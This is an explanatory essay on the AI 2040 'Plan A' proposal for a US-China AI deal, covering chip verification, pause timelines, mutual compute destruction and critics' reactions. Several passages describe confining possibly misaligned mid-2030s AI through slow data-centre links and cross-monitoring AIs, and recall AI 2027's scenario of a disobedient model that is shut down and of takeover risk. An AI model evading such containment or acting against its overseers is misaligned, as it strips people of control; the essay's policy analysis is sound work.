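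These priorities help explain how a vice president could read AI 2027 without learning what its authors wanted him to do. By 2026 the authors were paying somewhat more attention to such readers. According to Alexander, they moved a passage about auctioning galaxies out of the main text because they feared it would put off policymakers in Washington. But Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending the right policy even to an audience that would probably ignore it.

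### The deal, and how each side checks the other

In Plan A, a series of AI systems as alarming as Mythos convinces the US government in the late 2020s that it has lost control of events. Because its analysts keep warning that China would continue if America stopped, the president proposes a joint system of regulation in 2029, and China accepts. Alexander says China might do so because its leaders share American fears about social disruption and extinction, and because they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

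Neither government trusts the other, so AI 2040 assumes that each will cheat as much as it can. Inspectors from both countries watch the few companies that design AI chips, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the few factories that make them, to make sure new chips go only to licensed customers. The governments then search for existing chips. Most are in data centers too big and power-hungry to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. AI 2040 estimates that this search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Both countries move the chips they have found into licensed data centers, called whitesites, where the other side's auditors can inspect the monitoring equipment.

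In hardlyworking1's outline of the plan, in *Executive summary*, countries start by declaring their computing infrastructure and pausing all new training runs during a long negotiation. During the pause, monitors probably check only that chips are running existing models, which is easier than checking that a training run stays within agreed limits. Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that companies resume building more capable models in January 2030, once the governments are confident that they can prevent theft of the weights. If the governments were not confident by then, the pause could continue.

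From then on, companies do their AI research in public and disclose, in Kokotajlo's words to Axios, "everything but the model weights." This lets rivals and regulators around the world spot dangerous experiments. Dozens of companies can also catch up with the leaders, which makes it harder for one company or government to have the only superintelligence. But this openness gives away the American lead, which readers who took away only the competition message would want to protect.

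| Period in Plan A | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal, and new training stops |
| January 2030 | Companies resume training under joint monitoring |
| Early 2030s | Both governments raise the permitted level of AI at the same rate |
| Mid-2030s | They pause at AI about as able as the greatest human experts |
| Around 2040 | Superintelligence arrives, ten years later than it would have without the deal |

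The AI of the mid-2030s may still be misaligned, so the plan relies on confining it. The data centers' connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behavior. Billions of copies of these AIs work on alignment. The authors guess that the AIs could finish this work around 2040, but Alexander thought they should have until 2100 if they needed it.

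Even this slower progress makes economies grow at double-digit and then triple-digit rates, which creates another problem with China. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing 150 percent a year while China's grows 100 percent. America's economy would multiply by 2.5 each year and China's by 2, so over ten years the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow by a factor of (2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰, or about 9. America could then crush China without reaching superintelligence first. The governments therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor.

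### What happens if someone cheats or quits

If China hid the 1.5 percent of its chips that inspectors cannot find and secretly trained a military AI on them, the authors calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Plan A's most direct answer to Vance is that even if China did not really pause, its secret project would be so slow that the monitored companies could develop safe AI first. But the deal cannot safely last forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, inspectors will no longer be able to find every machine that matters.

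An open breakdown of the deal could be worse. Larsen reports Tom Davidson's warning that the deal would build up "dry tinder." Companies would keep adding chips that the rules barred them from using for research on more powerful AI. If the rules collapsed, companies could turn all of those chips to that research at once. Larsen estimates that cutting research computing power to a tenth makes a takeoff about six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds in reverse, a tenfold increase in chips during the deal would shorten a one-year takeoff to about two months.

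As a remedy, *AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction," in which each country can destroy computing capacity that the other has built since the deal. It suggests kill switches that the rival controls, or data centers in third countries. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the Chinese data centers would be in Canada and the American ones in Mongolia. A country that abandoned the deal would expect to lose its new data centers, and the race would resume from roughly where it stood in 2029. Hendrycks and colleagues also proposed that states deter one another through sabotage, but in their proposal a rival attacks when it sees a bid for dominance, whereas in Plan A both governments agree beforehand to make themselves vulnerable.

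The authors don't think Plan A is likely to happen. Friedman reports that individually they gave it a 3 to 15 percent chance, and estimated about a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. By those figures, there is only about a 2 to 8 percent chance that governments adopt the plan and keep it intact for a decade. Alexander points to discouraging precedents in arms control, including the nuclear agreement with Iran, which by his account barely lasted two years. The authors defend Plan A as the least bad plan they know of.

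### Did the design of AI 2027 teach competition?

SE Gyges had blamed the plot of AI 2027 for making officials think about beating China. Gyges's argument depends on three features of the story: a rival is close behind, a small lead is decisive, and the side that slows down still wins. Plan A shows which of these the authors still believe.

AI 2027 presents China as a close rival, about six months behind OpenBrain. One chapter is titled "China Wakes Up," and OpenBrain sets out to win "twin arms races" against Chinese and American competitors. But the American competitors are three to nine months behind, so China starts out no closer than they are. It also has far fewer chips and needs to steal Agent-2 to keep up. The scenario does not seem to exaggerate the threat, since one of Plan A's critics put America's real lead in 2026 at about eight months. It also shows how the race escalates, because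 China's leader commits to AI only after hawks warn him that the race can no longer be ignored. A reader could conclude that American speed provokes China, but few people who want to win a race would notice that first.

The text also contains the second feature, since the research multiplier turns months into years. But the race ending shows that a lead does not guarantee that anyone controls the AI. The authors still believe that small leads matter. In a reply to a critic of Plan A, one of them wrote that a gap of a few months could be fatal. Their new scenario uses the same idea differently, as a reason for the country that is behind to accept a deal.

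The third feature appears only in the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain gathers most of the country's usable chips and beats China, which never paused. A reader could conclude that a country can slow down without losing, which would have helped Vance. A reader could just as easily conclude that slowing down is safe only for a country with enough chips to win anyway. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending second, and say they were not trying to reach any particular ending when they wrote the first.

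AI 2040 moves away from this part of the story. It says the leader of a race is unlikely to have much of a lead or to slow down alone. It also summarizes AI 2027's prediction as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power." By that description, the American victory in the slowdown ending was a bad outcome too. An official who read only AI 2027 could easily have missed this, because that ending has aligned AI and elections in China.

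All three features are therefore present, and they make AI 2027 easy to read as a case for racing, but they support racing only if the reader also believes that American AI will obey Americans. That belief is false in one ending, and in the other it becomes true only after OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and starts again.

Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, saw early how this could happen. On April 8, 2025, five days after the scenario came out, he predicted that AI would frighten people with hacking before it did with bioweapons. He thought this would be bad for anyone who wanted a pause, because people would say America couldn't let China's "army of auto-hackers" get ahead. A month later, Vance told Ross Douthat that he worried about the end of cybersecurity, then said China might not pause.

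### Reactions to Plan A

No US official or legislator appears to have publicly responded to Plan A. Axios, which broke the story, reported no reaction from officials but described a gridlocked Congress and an administration that had only recently accepted the idea of AI safety. Most published reactions came from newsletter writers and bloggers, and most of them objected to the proposed deal rather than to the claim that AI is dangerous.

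Friedman made the most thorough case that Plan A was politically impossible. He accepted that both countries could reasonably fear uncontrolled AI, but argued that this would not settle which of them keeps the lead. Plan A would attract Beijing by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. A deal that preserved America's advantage would look to Beijing like containment. He added that China's leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they controlled.

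This objection shows how much the deal depends on the loss-of-control warning. A president who believes the United States can control its AI would be trading a winning lead for parity. The sacrifice is much smaller if the president expects to lose control of the AI, because the lead would then be unusable anyway. Plan A is therefore an answer to Vance's question only for someone who doubts that an AI's builders will control it, whereas Vance's fear of an AI run by China assumed that they would.

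Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubted that China would see any need to sign. China already leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, and as a confident rising power it may not believe that an eight-month gap in AI will ruin it. One of Plan A's authors conceded that their explanation of why China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or failed to see how dangerous a gap of a few months could be. He added that America would then have more reason to want one. That is true, but both governments must want a deal at the same time, and whichever is ahead will always be more reluctant.

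The same critic complained that AI 2040 works out how countries would destroy one another's data centers but not how they would settle a disagreement. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the US president calls Xi, and the two "bargain and threaten" until Xi agrees that both countries will ban it. The critic asked whether the plan was to hold a regular Cuban Missile Crisis. The author replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that even muddling through in the open would be better than the present situation.

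The threat of destruction may also deter less well than the nuclear threat it is modeled on. The critic pointed out that radar can detect a missile launch, but only a panel of experts who disagreed with each other could judge whether an AI takeoff had begun. A country that depended less on AI chips than its rival might trigger the destruction on purpose and come out ahead. Friedman also worried about false alarms, since a government that feared losing its data centers might strike first.

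Some of the equipment for checking compliance does not exist yet. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, judged in *Recent work on AI workload verification* in December 2026 that a treaty to stop training now would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warned against relying entirely on the first kind of check in Plan A, which confirms only that chips are running permitted models. Money and time could solve these problems, unlike Friedman's, and Alexander thought the technology would take only one or two years to prepare.

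A different kind of complaint was that the plan could work and still be bad for privacy. *Is it Actually a Deal?* calculated that AI services guaranteed not to keep their users' words could run on the equivalent of only 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while services without that guarantee could use 100 billion, a million times as many. Governments could then monitor almost everything people did with AI. The Plan A author replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of chips went to services with the guarantee, and that rival plans would concentrate power even more.

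Fewer critics rejected the premise. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, thought the scenario's economic argument was weak even if one accepted its technological argument, and wondered how that affected the policies based on it. Another critic did not deny that a sharp takeoff could happen, but said the authors accepted it too readily. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, found them "overly optimistic, but not crazy," and thought the plan could still work with much slower economic growth.

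One reader of the announcement thought the authors had misjudged politicians in another way, arguing that politicians see AI and China as separate issues and would connect them only after accepting the AI safety community's view of the world. The record in Washington suggests otherwise. Vance and most members at the House hearing in June 2025 linked AI to China immediately, but they seldom accepted the other half of the authors' view, that Americans might lose control of their own AI.

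The authors have also considered acting without China at first. Larsen listed a "domestic-first" version among the serious alternatives to Plan A. Under it, America would regulate its own companies enough to reduce the risk of an AI takeover to an acceptable level, other countries might follow, and the deal would come later if it was still needed. By the end of July, Kokotajlo favored this order, partly because he thought slowing America would slow China too. If he is right, a unilateral start would be less dangerous than Vance feared, but a slower China could still catch up during a long pause.

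In his opening statement to the Senate that September, Kokotajlo presented only the domestic half of the plan. Gary Peters worried at the hearing that China might not adopt similar limits, which was the problem Kokotajlo and his colleagues had spent a year trying to solve.
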